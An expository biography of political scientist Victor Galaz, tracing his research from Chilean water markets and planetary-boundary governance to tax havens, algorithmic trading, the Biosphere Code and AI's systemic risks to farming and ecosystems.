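# Victor Galaz: a political scientist's career from environmental governance to artificial intelligence

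## Training, institutions and posts

Victor Galaz is a Swedish political scientist who studies how societies govern environmental risks that spread quickly and cross borders. He is an associate professor at Stockholm University's Stockholm Resilience Centre and directs a programme at the Beijer Institute of Ecological Economics, which belongs to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. He first studied conflicts over water, then global environmental risks and finance, and now works largely on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people, ecosystems and the climate.

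Galaz is a political scientist, not a computer scientist, and his standing on AI comes from years of studying, in other settings, what happens when tightly connected systems change faster than the institutions that govern them. In *Getting to grips with complexity*, a Stockholm Resilience Centre profile from his time as deputy director, he grouped infectious disease, information technology and financial systems together because risks in all of them emerge abruptly and cascade from one level to the next. The profile also covers stock trading, where algorithms complete hundreds of thousands of transactions in seconds, too fast for human traders to keep up. AI extends that problem to many more areas of life. The Beijer Institute similarly describes the programme Galaz directs as research on a world in which increasingly intelligent autonomous systems create new links between society, ecosystems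 and technology.

### Two institutions in Stockholm

The Beijer Institute is the older of his two employers. According to the Beijer Foundation's *The Beijer Institute*, a donation from the foundation established it in 1975, and it took its present form in 1991, when its main field became ecological economics, which treats the economy as part of the natural world and dependent on it. The institute runs international research programmes, workshops and training, with advice from a scientific board that the Academy appoints. Its *People* page lists about twenty staff and many more fellows at universities abroad. The institute's *Annual report 2023/2024* (2024) covers four research programmes: seafood; behaviour and economics; cities; and governance, technology and complexity. Galaz directs the last of these.

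Johan Rockström and Carl Folke founded the Stockholm Resilience Centre in 2007 with money from Mistra, a Swedish foundation for environmental research. It is a joint initiative of Stockholm University and the Beijer Institute, and is part of the university's Faculty of Science. The Centre's *Roots of resilience* reports 160 researchers and staff, under the direction of Line Gordon. The Centre does research and teaching on subjects from local food systems to global financial markets.

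People move easily between the Stockholm Resilience Centre and the Beijer Institute. Folke co-founded the Centre and directed the Beijer Institute until he retired. The Centre's *Building on a legacy* (2026) records that Emily Boyd succeeded him at the institute on 1 September 2025. Gordon sits on the Beijer board. Galaz's double affiliation is therefore ordinary, and much of his work lists both institutions.

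Both institutions also use terms that recur throughout his writing. Resilience is the capacity of a society, an ecosystem or both together to absorb shocks and keep developing. A fishing village is more resilient if it can turn to other species or other sources of income when a fish stock collapses. The biosphere is the thin layer of life on Earth, including all ecosystems, on which human societies depend. The Anthropocene is the proposed name for the present period, in which human activity is a main force of change on the planet.

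Planetary boundaries are estimated limits within which the Earth system stays stable enough for human societies. A summary on The Solutions Journal's *Victor Galaz* page lists nine processes with such limits: climate change, biodiversity loss, ozone depletion, ocean acidification, flows of nutrients such as nitrogen, land-use change, freshwater use, particles in the atmosphere, and the release of "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals. Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads and damages the whole. A familiar example is a bank whose collapse freezes lending at other banks. Galaz also applies the idea to ecosystems and digital technology.

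### Water, power and game theory

Galaz took a first degree that combined social and natural sciences, then a doctorate in political science at the University of Gothenburg. His thesis, *Power in the Commons* (Galaz, 2006), examined the politics of water management institutions in Sweden and Chile, and he defended it on 27 January 2006. The article *Stealing from the Poor?* (Galaz, 2004) illustrates his early method. It used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to examine whether Chile's market in water rights harms the poorest people.

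Chile's military government created the country's water market with the Water Code of 1981, which separated water rights from land rights and made them freely tradable private property. The Code left the state only a minimal role in disputes. An owner who loses water to a neighbour can go to the local water user association or to court. The World Bank promoted the system as a model for other countries. Economists and Chilean officials tended to treat its social costs as negligible because few rights changed hands and there were few reports of theft from poor users. Galaz rejected both grounds. New market rules change the behaviour even of people who never trade, and a low number of complaints is reassuring only if victims normally complain.

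His game assumes, as advocates of the market do, that water users pursue their own interests and that institutions help determine what those interests are. Player A is an urban water company upstream, and player B is a group of peasant farmers downstream. A player cooperates (C) by keeping to the acknowledged division of water and defects (D) by challenging it, either by taking more water or, as a victim of theft, by contesting it. The company moves first. The table ranks the four outcomes for each player from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

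| Company, farmers | What happens | Company's rank | Farmers' rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | Both keep to their rights | 2 | 2 |
| D, C | The company takes water and the farmers accept it | 1 | 3 |
| C, D | The farmers take water and the company accepts it | 4 | 1 |
| D, D | Conflict before the association or in court | 3 | 4 |

The solution comes from reasoning backwards, starting with the farmers' choice. Once the company has taken the water, they put up with the loss, their third-ranked outcome, because a legal fight is their worst. The company can foresee this and prefers free water to honest sharing, so it takes the water. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone.

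The argument depends on how the farmers rank their last two outcomes. If they preferred a court case to giving way, and the company had no reason to fear theft by them, the company would be choosing between conflict, its third preference, and the status quo, its second. It would then do better to leave the water alone. Much of the article therefore presents evidence that Chilean farmers would rather lose water than sue.

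Lawyers' fees for a case came to about $670, plus $140 for an appeal, while 65% of small producers had a yearly income per head of $490 or less. An ordinary civil case took 1,009 days on average in 1992–93. In a survey of low-income households in three cities, 88.7% agreed that Chile has one kind of justice for the rich and another for the poor, and 84.2% thought it a waste of time to report a robbery or assault. Water user associations helped little, because they gave one vote per water right, which favours large owners, and many farmers lacked the registered rights required for membership. The government agency for small-scale farming spent six years trying to register farmers' water communities and managed to register 5% of those it had intended to.

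The same weak institutions do not help the poor to steal from the rich. A water company can pay for lawyers and hydrological studies, so its threat to sue is credible. Galaz turned the contrast into a rule for a wealthy user who needs more water. Stealing pays when

p × s < e and p × s < b

where p is the probability that the theft leads to a conflict, s the cost of losing that conflict, e the cost of using existing water more efficiently and b the price of buying rights. At the time, the right to one litre per second cost anywhere from $145 to $21,400. Where water was dear and the neighbours were poor, the sum could easily favour theft. The model also has an awkward implication for public information campaigns: the more farmers learn about how earlier cases went, the less likely they are to go to court.

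The Chilean case of Las Pataguas, near Santiago, supports the claim that suing is rarely worth the trouble. Farmers there won rulings against a real estate investor in 1986 and 1991, but the investor kept diverting their water. However, the dispute began in the early 1970s, before the Water Code existed, so the market cannot have started it. The farmers also went to court, which the strict form of the model rules out. If the theory predicts that thefts go unreported, a shortage of reports is consistent with the theory, but also with a shortage of thefts. Galaz acknowledged that finding unreported cases would take extensive field studies.

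He also took up the objection that powerful people take water from the poor under public systems as well, and that a market at least lets them buy it instead. He replied that a market relies unusually heavily on courts and private bargaining, where the poor are weakest, and that a would-be thief can learn from market prices exactly what the water is worth. This is a reason to expect more theft under a market, but he did not compare theft rates under different systems to confirm it. He did not deny that some small farmers in northern Chile earned money by leasing out their water during droughts. He concluded that countries copying the Chilean model should first deal with the courts and associations on which it depends, and that more regulation would not be enough. He remained concerned with institutions that fail under pressure, and a decade later, in a 2014 book, he named a global version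 of the problem the "Anthropocene gap".

### Posts since 2006

Galaz moved to Stockholm after his doctorate and made his career at the Stockholm Resilience Centre. Mistra and the Academy, which had both helped pay for the Chilean study, also helped create the Centre. Most of the dates below come from the Centre's current biography of him, *Victor Galaz*.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2006–2015 | Research theme leader at the Centre |
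| 2014–2015 | Acting executive director at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences |
| 2015–2018 | Joint deputy science director of the Centre, with Line Gordon and Henrik Österblom |
| 2018–2023 | Deputy director of the Centre |
| 2021–2023 | Member of the governing board of Sida, the Swedish government's development aid agency |
| By April 2024 to the present | Director of the Centre's PhD programme |

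The first date is slightly odd, since the Centre opened only in 2007. It may reflect preparatory work or the year he finished his doctorate.

The biography gives the title and years of Galaz's post at the Academy but does not name a programme, and he seems unlikely to have been executive director of the whole Academy. The most likely programme is Global Economic Dynamics and the Biosphere, a separate research programme of the Academy that the Beijer Institute's *Who we are* (2019) lists among its core partners. An older biography, Earth System Governance's *Victor Galaz*, describes him as a senior academy fellow who co-led that programme's work on finance. This makes the connection plausible, but the available evidence does not confirm it.

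Alongside these posts, he belonged to a 2011–2012 expert group on geo-engineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, under the Convention on Biological Diversity. The biography also lists him as co-lead of a Lancet commission on health and climate change from 2013 to 2015, and as an adviser to a European Union group on innovation policy in 2017.

Galaz was deputy director of the Stockholm Resilience Centre for five years. In *Lisen Schultz new Deputy Director* (2023), the Centre announced that Schultz would replace him on 1 July 2023. She still held the post in November 2026, when the Centre's *Scientific evidence and policymaking need better matchmaking* (2026) named her as deputy director. Two outdated pages, the Beijer Institute's *Victor Galaz* and the *Victor Galaz* page on the Centre's executive training site, still gave him the title in July 2026.

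### Present roles

Galaz remains associate professor and director of the PhD programme at the Centre, and programme director for Governance, Technology and Complexity at the Beijer Institute. He is also editor-in-chief of the journal *Current Opinion in Environmental Sustainability*. He had been one of its co-editors-in-chief since 2021, according to the 2024 version of the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Victor Galaz* page.

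Galaz is also a member of the international Science Panel for the Amazon and sits on the advisory panel of Amazonia Forever, an Inter-American Development Bank programme. He is a senior adviser to Natura Tech LAC, a programme that explores responsible uses of new technology to protect and restore biodiversity in Latin America and the Caribbean. According to F&F's *Victor Galaz*, he also writes for the culture page of the Swedish daily newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

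There is no sign that Galaz changed posts in late 2026. In October the Stockholm Resilience Centre included him among its researchers in *24 Centre researchers ranked among top 2% most cited scientists globally* (2026). The only item about him in the Beijer Institute's *News & events* list, which runs to 1 December, announces a book.

*Hav av öar* ("Sea of Islands"; Galaz, 2026) is in Swedish and has little to do with his academic posts. It tells the story of the Marshall Islands in the Pacific, where the United States exploded 67 nuclear bombs between 1946 and 1958. Galaz opens with the hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954 and the people on nearby atolls who mistook its fallout for snow. He argues that the climate crisis and the growing risk of nuclear war are inseparable, and that humanity cannot survive one without confronting the other. The islands are his main case because their people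 have lived with both.

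## Research on governing planetary risks

Galaz spent much of the decade after his thesis on the larger problem of who governs risks that cross borders, move fast and trigger one another. A country that loses its fish to other countries' fleets, or suffers an epidemic that began abroad, usually has no equivalent of the court where a Chilean farmer who lost water to a company could, in principle, bring a case.

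### Cooperation without a world government

*Looming global-scale failures and missing institutions*, published in *Science* by Walker, Barrett and colleagues (2009), argued that human activity was creating global problems faster than countries could build institutions to handle them. Galaz was one of its twenty authors, along with Folke and the economist Kenneth Arrow. Its examples included food crises, climate disruption, new diseases and antibiotic resistance.

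They traced these problems to free riding. Every country gains if all of them fish less, but each gains even more if only the others cut back. A state can force people within its borders to cooperate, but nobody can force states to do so, and competition between them can undermine even the partial solutions that international bodies offer.

The authors wanted agreements that make each country better off joining than staying out, with penalties for countries that cheat. According to a press summary circulated by Bendien (2009) in *Spectres of the future*, they pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as one example of global action. They expected the major powers to enforce such agreements, and thought that legitimacy would depend on acceptance by many different countries, businesses and civil society groups. One author, the coral reef scientist Terry Hughes,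 stressed that they were not asking countries to give up sovereignty.

The plan needs some of the cooperation it is meant to produce, because major powers are also tempted to free-ride, and those that enforce it bear the burden while everyone shares the benefit.

### How a crisis cascades

Free riding explains why countries do too little about problems they can see coming, but some crises come as surprises. Galaz, Moberg and colleagues (2011), in *Institutional and political leadership dimensions of cascading ecological crises*, studied abrupt ecological changes that grow into social crises as they spread from one system or place to another. If a coral reef collapses, for example, fish stocks may follow, and then the food supply of people along the coast. Galaz and his colleagues found that such crises differ from other emergencies in three main ways: there is little early warning, the ecological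 change is abrupt, and it crosses scales that decision-makers are not equipped to cover.

Galaz, Biermann and colleagues (2011), in *Planetary Boundaries*, explained in more detail when institutions fall behind. The danger is greatest when an environmental change feeds on itself and

- does not resemble anything the institutions have dealt with before;
- has causes that scientists or the public dispute;
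- sets off further effects that spread quickly;
- falls into gaps in monitoring, or between agencies that do not pool what they know.

Their main example was the rapid expansion of biofuels made from crops. Low grain stocks, expensive energy, rising demand for food and financial speculation all contributed to its effects. Growing more biofuel crops put more pressure on land, fresh water and biodiversity, and used more nitrogen and phosphorus. Of these areas, only biodiversity had an international regime, which they called weak. No institution was responsible for the whole chain.

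Scattered information adds to the delay. The UN's food and environment agencies, the World Bank and a marine research council each track some of the effects of warming and acidification on the ocean. They have different goals and cultures, and such organisations are often reluctant to share information. Scientific assessments are also slow, and researchers were already pressing the UN's climate panel to report more often.

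Even if information flowed freely, institutions would face another obstacle. Gradual change calls for predictable routines and repeated negotiation, while a sudden crisis calls for improvisation, and an institution that is good at one tends to be bad at the other. This point comes from a 2008 article by Galaz and Andreas Duit. Better warnings may not help much either, because governments that hear about a coming threshold may prepare for life beyond it instead of trying to avoid crossing it.

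### What Galaz and his co-authors proposed

The obvious remedy is a single powerful world environment organisation. Galaz and colleagues doubted it would work: negotiations would be slow and could end in deliberately vague commitments, and a central body might make decisions more complicated. They put more hope in four other measures:

- regular scientific assessments that cover several planetary boundaries together;
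- general legal principles for settling conflicts between treaties, much as the World Trade Organization's founding agreement does for trade law;
- networks of governments, agencies and other groups, with international organisations as coordinators;
- support for experiments in technology and management, together with rules for their side effects.

The third measure is an example of polycentric governance, in which many decision-making centres work alongside one another with none in charge. The authors acknowledged having little evidence that such networks match institutions more closely to ecological change, and they saw that members might avoid responsibility or push costs onto outsiders. The fourth measure drew on national experiments, especially in the Netherlands. Nobody knew whether these would work internationally, and the proposals as a whole are closer to a research agenda than a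 plan for reform.

Several collaborators recur in this work. Folke brought the study of people and ecosystems as one connected system. Frank Biermann, a political scientist then in Amsterdam, had led the science plan for research on "earth system governance", the approach the paper used. Beatrice Crona worked on ocean governance and global connections, and Henrik Österblom on fisheries and marine ecosystems. Per Olsson studied how societies transform the way they manage ecosystems, the work most relevant to the proposals about innovation. *Global environmental governance and planetary boundaries* (2012) cites a second paper, by Galaz, Crona, Österblom, Olsson and Folke, on polycentric responses to climate change, ocean acidification and the loss of marine life.

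Governments still lack much of what these papers called for. Global Tipping Points' *Cascade governance* (2023) states that few policymakers have the capacity to manage cascades, and recommends prevention as the main goal because prediction and intervention both remain unreliable.

### The Anthropocene gap

Galaz brought these arguments together in *Global Environmental Governance, Technology and Politics: The Anthropocene Gap* (2014). The Anthropocene gap is his name for the mismatch between fast, connected global risks and slow, rigid governing institutions. The book develops the idea through planetary boundaries, epidemics, geo-engineering and financial markets, including automated trading. In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Will technology save the day?* (2014), Galaz explained that the book was about the strain that environmental change and new technology place on political institutions,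 not about climate policy or green technology in general. He wanted institutions that were robust enough for complex problems but left room for safe experiments and continuous learning.

The book presents technology both as a source of risk and as a help to collective action. Geo-engineering is a clear example of this tension. Adding iron to the ocean could make algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide, but the effects might reach far beyond the country that did it. In their planetary boundaries paper, Galaz and his co-authors used this controversial scheme to argue that support for innovation needs to come with international principles for resolving conflicts. Debates on geo-engineering also concern whether to create a new institution or adapt old ones. Galaz returned to the subject in a 2012 article on governance and research needs and in "Climate engineering reconsidered", published in 2014.

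Galaz also studied disease, where cascades had already happened. From 2012 to 2016 he was a theme leader in Dynamic Drivers of Disease in Africa, a research consortium that included the STEPS Centre and the Institute of Development Studies in Britain. He and his colleagues mapped how social, ecological and technological changes combine to raise the risk of zoonotic diseases, which pass from animals to people. The Lancet Commission he co-led approached health through climate policy. Its 2015 report, *Health and climate change*, had 1,311 citations by February 2024, more than any other work in exaly's list of his publications.

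The response to the book was friendly, though much of the praise came from people close to Galaz. Edward Elgar Publishing's page for *Global Environmental Governance, Technology and Politics* carries endorsements from Folke, a regular co-author; Will Steffen and Michael Schoon, who later worked with Galaz; and Melissa Leach of the Institute of Development Studies. Mike Childs of Friends of the Earth welcomed the book's challenge to the environmental writer Mark Lynas, whom he associated with the view that technology will solve everything. A reviewer in the journal Law, Innovation and Technology found the book "balanced in its outlook, well researched". The legal scholar Kim (2015), in *Global Environmental Governance, Technology and Politics*, connected it with earlier research on whether institutions fit the problems they govern, and with Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources.

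Planetary boundaries, on which the book relies, were more contested. Some critics doubted that they were politically useful. In *Planetary Boundaries and Earth System Governance*, Biermann (2012) welcomed them as a statement of what governance should achieve, but called them "a social construct" and pointed to the political conflict over where to set them. Galaz did not treat them as purely scientific either, and his paper with Biermann warned that rich and poor countries could disagree about what counts as safe. He also defended the idea in a one-page piece in *Nature* in 2012, titled "Planetary boundaries concept is valuable".

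The Montreal Protocol is a harder test for the idea of an Anthropocene gap. It is a conventional treaty between states, yet Galaz and his co-authors considered it effective, while they judged the Convention on Biological Diversity weak in practice. Speed and rigidity alone cannot explain the difference. The idea is more useful for describing what tends to go wrong than for predicting which institutions will fail.

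Galaz later edited *Global Challenges, Governance, and Complexity* (2019), which widened the discussion to law, economics, ethics and leadership. The bookseller Schweitzer lists thirteen chapters in the book. The ecologist Simon Levin wrote on robustness, Kim on networks of institutions, and Miguel Centeno and three other researchers on the regulation of systemic risk. Galaz wrote the chapter "Simple solutions for complexity?" with the political scientists Guy Peters and Jon Pierre.

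### Tax havens

Finance shapes the environment, along with treaties and international agencies. Companies need capital to clear land or run fishing fleets, and the people who supply it may live on another continent. Galaz thought many in finance wrongly regarded ecology as peripheral to their work. In 2016 he began leading Earth System Finance, a project that traced how money flows to ecosystems that help stabilize the climate. The Centre ran it with the Academy's programme on Global Economic Dynamics and the Biosphere, where Crona was executive director.

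That April, journalists published the Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore companies. The leak prompted Galaz, Crona, Österblom and three others to write *Tax havens and global environmental degradation* (2018). Until then, most evidence linking tax havens to environmental harm had come from reporters investigating single cases. The researchers wanted a wider picture, and the Central Bank of Brazil had published hundreds of documents recording transfers of foreign capital to companies in the country.

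They selected nine large companies in two industries that drive deforestation in the Amazon. According to Ortolani's *Tax havens and Brazilian Amazon deforestation linked*, the beef companies were Bertin, JBS, Marfrig and Minerva, which had 38% of Brazil's slaughter capacity in 2009. The soy companies were Bunge, Cargill, Archer Daniels Midland, Louis Dreyfus and Amaggi, which owned 48% of soy-crushing capacity from 1999 to 2009.

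Between October 2000 and August 2011, these companies received $26.9 billion in foreign capital. About $18.4 billion of it, or 68%, came through tax havens, and the Cayman Islands were the largest source. Bunge received $6.9 billion, 90% of its foreign capital, from its own Cayman subsidiaries. Archer Daniels Midland took nearly all its foreign loans, about $1.7 billion, from subsidiaries in the Cayman Islands.

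Earthsight's *Beef firm at centre of corruption scandal channelled $1.7bn through tax havens* quotes the study's explanation of "debt loading", in which a company's subsidiary in a tax haven lends to its operation in a high-tax country, reducing the company's tax bill and possibly earning it a deduction. The practice is legal, and the companies that replied to the researchers said they complied with the law and pointed to their environmental policies.

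The study could not show that the money paid for clearing any forest. The companies could spend it anywhere in their operations, and the researchers could not trace it to a particular ranch or field. They conceded that "direct proof of causality remains elusive", ICIJ reported in *New study raises red flags on tax haven role in environmental destruction* (2018). The data stop in August 2011 because Brazil suspended the publication requirement. The 68% figure alone also does not show that beef and soy companies use tax havens more than other industries do. Showing that would require the same calculation for other industries, such as mining or car making.

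Jean-Baptiste Jouffray did the fisheries analysis, which combined vessel registers with lists of ships caught in illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing. Of the listed ships with known flags, 70% were sailing, or had once sailed, under the flag of a tax haven, most often Belize or Panama. Only 4% of all fishing vessels had such a flag at the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because only the 70% figure includes past flags. Some tax havens also do little to police the ships they register, so weak enforcement may attract illegal operators as much as low taxes or secrecy.

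According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *The hidden environmental consequences of tax havens* (2018), the study proposed that governments treat the lost tax revenue as an indirect subsidy to the industries concerned, and that bodies such as UN Environment assess its environmental impact. A subsidy can contribute to environmental damage without directly funding it, so this approach does not require tracing each dollar, but it does require an estimate of how much the companies would have produced without the tax saving, which the study did not provide.

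### Shareholders and tipping elements

In *Finance and the Earth system*, Galaz, Crona and colleagues (2018) looked for investors with influence over "tipping elements", parts of the climate system that can shift abruptly once pressure on them passes a threshold. One is the Amazon, where enough deforestation could turn rainforest into savanna. The study also covered the boreal forests of Canada and Russia, which affect how much sunlight the land reflects. Steffen brought expertise on the Earth system, and Bert Scholtens on finance.

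The team identified the industries that most change each forest, picked the largest companies in them and searched for shareholders that appeared in every region and industry. They found 16 such shareholders among 29 companies and named them "Financial Giants". Eleven were American. BlackRock, Vanguard and Norway's sovereign wealth fund each held shares in 18 of the companies.

The authors considered a combined stake of 10% enough to give investors a considerable say in how a company is run. The table shows in how many companies the combined stake passed that level, first for the "Big Three" asset managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) and then for all sixteen investors.

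| Forest | Companies studied | Big Three hold over 10% | All sixteen hold over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Brazil | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Boreal, Canada | 16 | 2 | 5 |
| Boreal, Russia | 5 | 3 | 3 |

These numbers describe potential influence, and only where owners are known. Seven of the 29 companies were private firms with no shareholder information. The authors also measured how concentrated ownership was, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

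H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one owner's percentage of the shares. A company with a single owner scores 10,000. The authors read a high score as a sign that shareholders have latent influence, but it can also mean that one shareholder has nearly all of it. If the stakes add up to no more than 100%, the largest must be at least H/100 per cent. The Russian company Sistema scored 5,265, which implies an owner with a majority, and that owner can outvote everyone else.

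Even investors with influence may not use it. BlackRock's stake in these companies was worth about $8 billion, or roughly 0.16% of its $5.1 trillion portfolio. The paper's figure of less than 0.01% appears to be a mistake. Funds that track a market index have little reason to pay for campaigns at individual companies, and each shareholder can wait for another to act. The 2009 article described the same free-rider problem among states.

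Galaz and colleagues noted that the Big Three were beginning to pool their funds' votes, and that some investors had come to see sustainability as part of their duty to clients. But they also cited research that found the Big Three tended to vote against environmental and social proposals from activist shareholders. The paper makes a good case that a few investors could press for change in several important forests at once, but gives much less reason to expect that they will.

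## The route from environmental monitoring to AI

Galaz's interest in AI is older than his work on shareholders. In an interview for the Goethe-Institut's *The Question Remains*, he dated it to the mid-2000s, when he noticed how the World Health Organization (WHO) was using unofficial online information to spot epidemics. The WHO had traditionally waited for governments to report outbreaks, but now software was searching online news for early signs, such as a sudden rise in sales of pain medication in Asia. For some time the practice had no clear official standing. Galaz was struck that a new source of information could change an organisation and the rules it worked under.

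### Searching the web for ecological warnings

Health Canada had developed the WHO's main tool, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network. According to Climate Shifts' *Using the internet as an early warning of ecological change*, it retrieved 2,000 to 3,000 news items a day in eight languages. About 30% were duplicates or irrelevant, and analysts sorted the rest. According to the Ecological Society of America's *Ecologists go online, the world benefits?*, the network caught the first hints of about 40% of some 200 outbreaks. One was a suspected flu outbreak in China in 2002, which turned out three months later to be SARS.

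Galaz, Crona and colleagues (2010), in *Can web crawlers revolutionize ecological monitoring?*, asked whether ecologists could do something similar. A web crawler is a program that moves through web pages automatically and collects specified information. Their main example was coral reefs. When unusually warm seas bleached corals around the world in 1997–98, observers shared what they saw through an email list. A crawler could gather such messages, along with blogs, news articles, reports and databases. A press release, *Internet can warn of ecological changes* (2009), set out three ways in which this material might give early warning:

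- **Pressure on the ecosystem.** Prices, catches and investment may change before an ecosystem does. The trade in live reef fish for restaurants in Asia tends to boom and then collapse, so a crawler could track advertisements, prices and the number of suppliers.
- **Signals from the ecosystem.** Some ecosystems behave differently before they collapse. Fish populations, for example, vary more in size when people overfish them. The researchers considered this approach less certain.
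- **Local changes.** An invasive species at one site, or the loss of one local population, may warn of similar changes elsewhere.

The researchers aimed to avoid "late warnings", which arrive after an ecosystem has shifted to a worse state. But scattered and incomplete data could produce what they called "information junkyards", so they wanted experts with local knowledge to interpret whatever the crawler found. The marine science blog Climate Shifts pointed out that expert review might use up the time the crawler had saved.

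Reefs are also harder to monitor in this way than epidemics, because a remote reef can die without anyone posting about it, while sick people go to clinics and journalists write about them. The article was a proposal, and the researchers had no working system to test. In a blog post, *Can information and communication technology help us save the planet?* (2009), they asked readers for tools, ideas and collaborators. Glen Barry of Ecological Internet replied, with some irritation, that his organisation had been crawling the web for its environmental search engines since 1999. Those engines helped people find pages, but a warning system also has to pick out the few changes that matter.

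Galaz later tested one part of the idea with Stefan Daume. Their paper *Anyone Know What Species This Is?* (2016) studied Twitter conversations in which people posted a plant or animal and others tried to identify it. In 71% of the identifications, the answer named a species rather than just a broader group. This figure measures how specific the answers were, not their accuracy. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A little bird told me* (2016) described the data quality as reasonably good, and the researchers saw the participants as possible recruits for organised citizen science.

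### Trading faster than people can react

In the health network, analysts reviewed the software's findings before anyone responded. Financial markets often have no such review. Trading algorithms also search news and social media for weak signals, but they trade on what they find within microseconds.

Galaz approached commodity markets through ecology. In 2015 he and four colleagues published the first map of algorithmic trading in commodity derivatives, contracts tied to the future price of goods such as wheat or cocoa. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Banking for ecologists* (2015) reports that they found such trading in all the major markets in the United States, Europe and Asia. Pension funds and hedge funds had also entered these markets, usually with little interest in the crops. The worry was that both developments might make prices swing more. In Vice's *We Need to Control Our Algorithms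 Before They Destroy the Environment*, Galaz explained how that could affect land. Bad data could make algorithms sell and prices crash, and farmers in poorer countries could then try to make up the loss by growing more. The map showed where algorithms traded but not whether this had happened to any farmer, and Galaz called for much better research on the effects.

Galaz and Pierre (2017), in *Superconnected, Complex and Ultrafast*, turned to the problem for governments. By early estimates, algorithms handled as much as 70% of trading volume in the United States. One firm had developed a chip that could help execute a trade in 740 billionths of a second. Galaz and Pierre called the result "hyperfunctionality", when one part of a system works so intensely that it harms the rest. They compared it to a gland that produces too much of a hormone and makes other organs ill.

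They gave two examples. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% and rebounded, all within about half an hour. In April 2013, someone hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted false news of an attack on the White House. Algorithms reacted, and the S&P 500 share index briefly lost $121 billion in value. The second case shows how the web crawler idea can fail, because software acted on a false early warning from the internet before any expert checked it.

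Both markets recovered quickly, so these cases are better evidence of surprise than of lasting damage. Algorithmic trading may also lower costs and make it easier to find a buyer. But Galaz and Pierre argued more generally that theories of governance assume either that a central authority has time to decide or that the parties have time to negotiate, and in algorithmic trading neither does. This was the Anthropocene gap between fast risks and slow institutions, with the risks now unfolding in fractions of a second. Regulators were trying to make trading more transparent, less connected and slower, but all of these efforts met fierce disagreement, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Superconnected, Complex and Ultrafast* (2017). Galaz and Pierre recommended more research on networks of public and private bodies, much as Galaz had done for planetary boundaries.

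### The Biosphere Code

By 2015 Galaz's interest in algorithms extended beyond finance. Algorithms also helped companies decide where to fish, move goods and look for minerals, and few people discussed how this affected ecosystems. On 4 October that year, just before a conference on sustainability, a group met in Stockholm to write the Biosphere Code, a set of principles for algorithms that affect the environment. The work took six months in all. The group modelled the code on the Oxford Principles of 2009, a short statement on geo-engineering that had started a wider debate.

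Next Nature's *The Biosphere Code Manifesto* (2015) lists twelve contributors. Four were from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, including Galaz and the ecologist Fredrik Moberg. The others included Anders Sandberg of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, a composer of algorithmic music, a game educator, a business scholar and a member of a cooperative that experimented with finance. The seven principles, in brief, are:

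1. People who write, manage or regulate algorithms should take responsibility for the effects on the biosphere and repair damage that comes to light.
2. Algorithms should serve humanity and the biosphere at large.
3. Benefits and risks should be shared fairly.
4. Algorithms should suit their setting, and people should be able to reprogram them when something goes wrong.
5. Algorithms should help societies cope with surprises, including errors in other algorithms.
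6. Code that affects the biosphere or personal privacy should be open source, and the public should know who collects which data and why.
7. Algorithms should be inspiring, playful and beautiful.

Galaz's earlier work is easy to recognise in the explanations. Under the third principle, the group warned that people who use the same algorithm may all act alike and create systemic risk. Under the fourth, they noted that an algorithm can stay fixed while its surroundings change. For the fifth, they gave the example of the hole in the ozone layer. By their account, satellites recorded the very low ozone levels, but software discarded the readings as errors, which delayed the discovery by almost a decade. They also warned against using algorithms only to maximise an ecosystem's yield of fish or timber at the cost of its resilience.

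Sandberg defended the project in *Don’t write evil algorithms*, a Uehiro Centre post on an Oxford blog about practical ethics. Many people who create algorithms are not software engineers, so professional codes for engineers do not cover them. He thought a voluntary code would be worthwhile if it led even one programmer to choose a better algorithm, since one programmer can affect a great many people.

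An anonymous reader objected that an elite had written the Code without any input from poor or disadvantaged people, and that banks and businesses could sign most of it and carry on as before. The reader proposed that anyone affected by an algorithm should be able to veto it. Sandberg asked what would happen if somebody vetoed long division or alphabetical sorting, and the reader replied that alphabetical order does disadvantage some people. It is hard to see how such a veto would work. The objection about banks and businesses is stronger, because the Code names no one to check whether a company has repaired the damage it caused.

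Galaz later told the Goethe-Institut that the Code "didn't have that much impact" and was meant to start a conversation, not to be a fixed protocol for companies. He also complained of a "gigantic gap" between people who develop AI and people who work on sustainability. He had made the same argument in The Conversation in April 2020. Stockholm University's *AI can tackle the climate emergency* quotes his appeal to technology companies, governments and civil society to work with sustainability scientists on principles for AI. The name of his initiative, AI, People & Planet, refers to both subjects.

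### Counting companies and principles

The Code's principles needed evidence. Galaz found help at Princeton University, where the sociologist Miguel Centeno's Global Systemic Risk group studied how failures spread through supply chains and infrastructure. Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and specialists in law, cities, farming and online behaviour also joined. Their fifteen-author paper, *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021), surveyed AI in farming, forestry and the extraction of marine resources, and described four systemic risks.

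*Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, an earlier discussion paper by Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021), gives the details of the survey. Between July 2018 and February 2020, the team ran about 2,000 web searches and went through industry reports to find companies that sold sensors, robots, drones or data analysis in these industries. They found 424 organisations, but dropped 37 that they could not contact and 48, such as universities, that did not fit. Of the remaining 339 companies, 275 worked in farming, 53 in aquaculture and marine extraction, and 11 in forestry.

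For investment data, they used Crunchbase, a commercial database. *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*, Baum's summary of the journal article for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gives a total of $8.5 billion for 2007–2020. The United States had by far the most companies, but investment in China was almost 3.5 times as large as in the United States, so American companies cannot have received much more than $1.9 billion.

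These figures are rough. Crunchbase had funding information for only 177 of the 339 companies in the discussion paper, so the true total is probably higher, and the missing data could change the comparison between countries. The team searched in English, which they acknowledged might bias the list. The companies' sales pitches also contain little information about use, and a map of firms that sell farm software cannot show how many farmers rely on it or how much land it affects.

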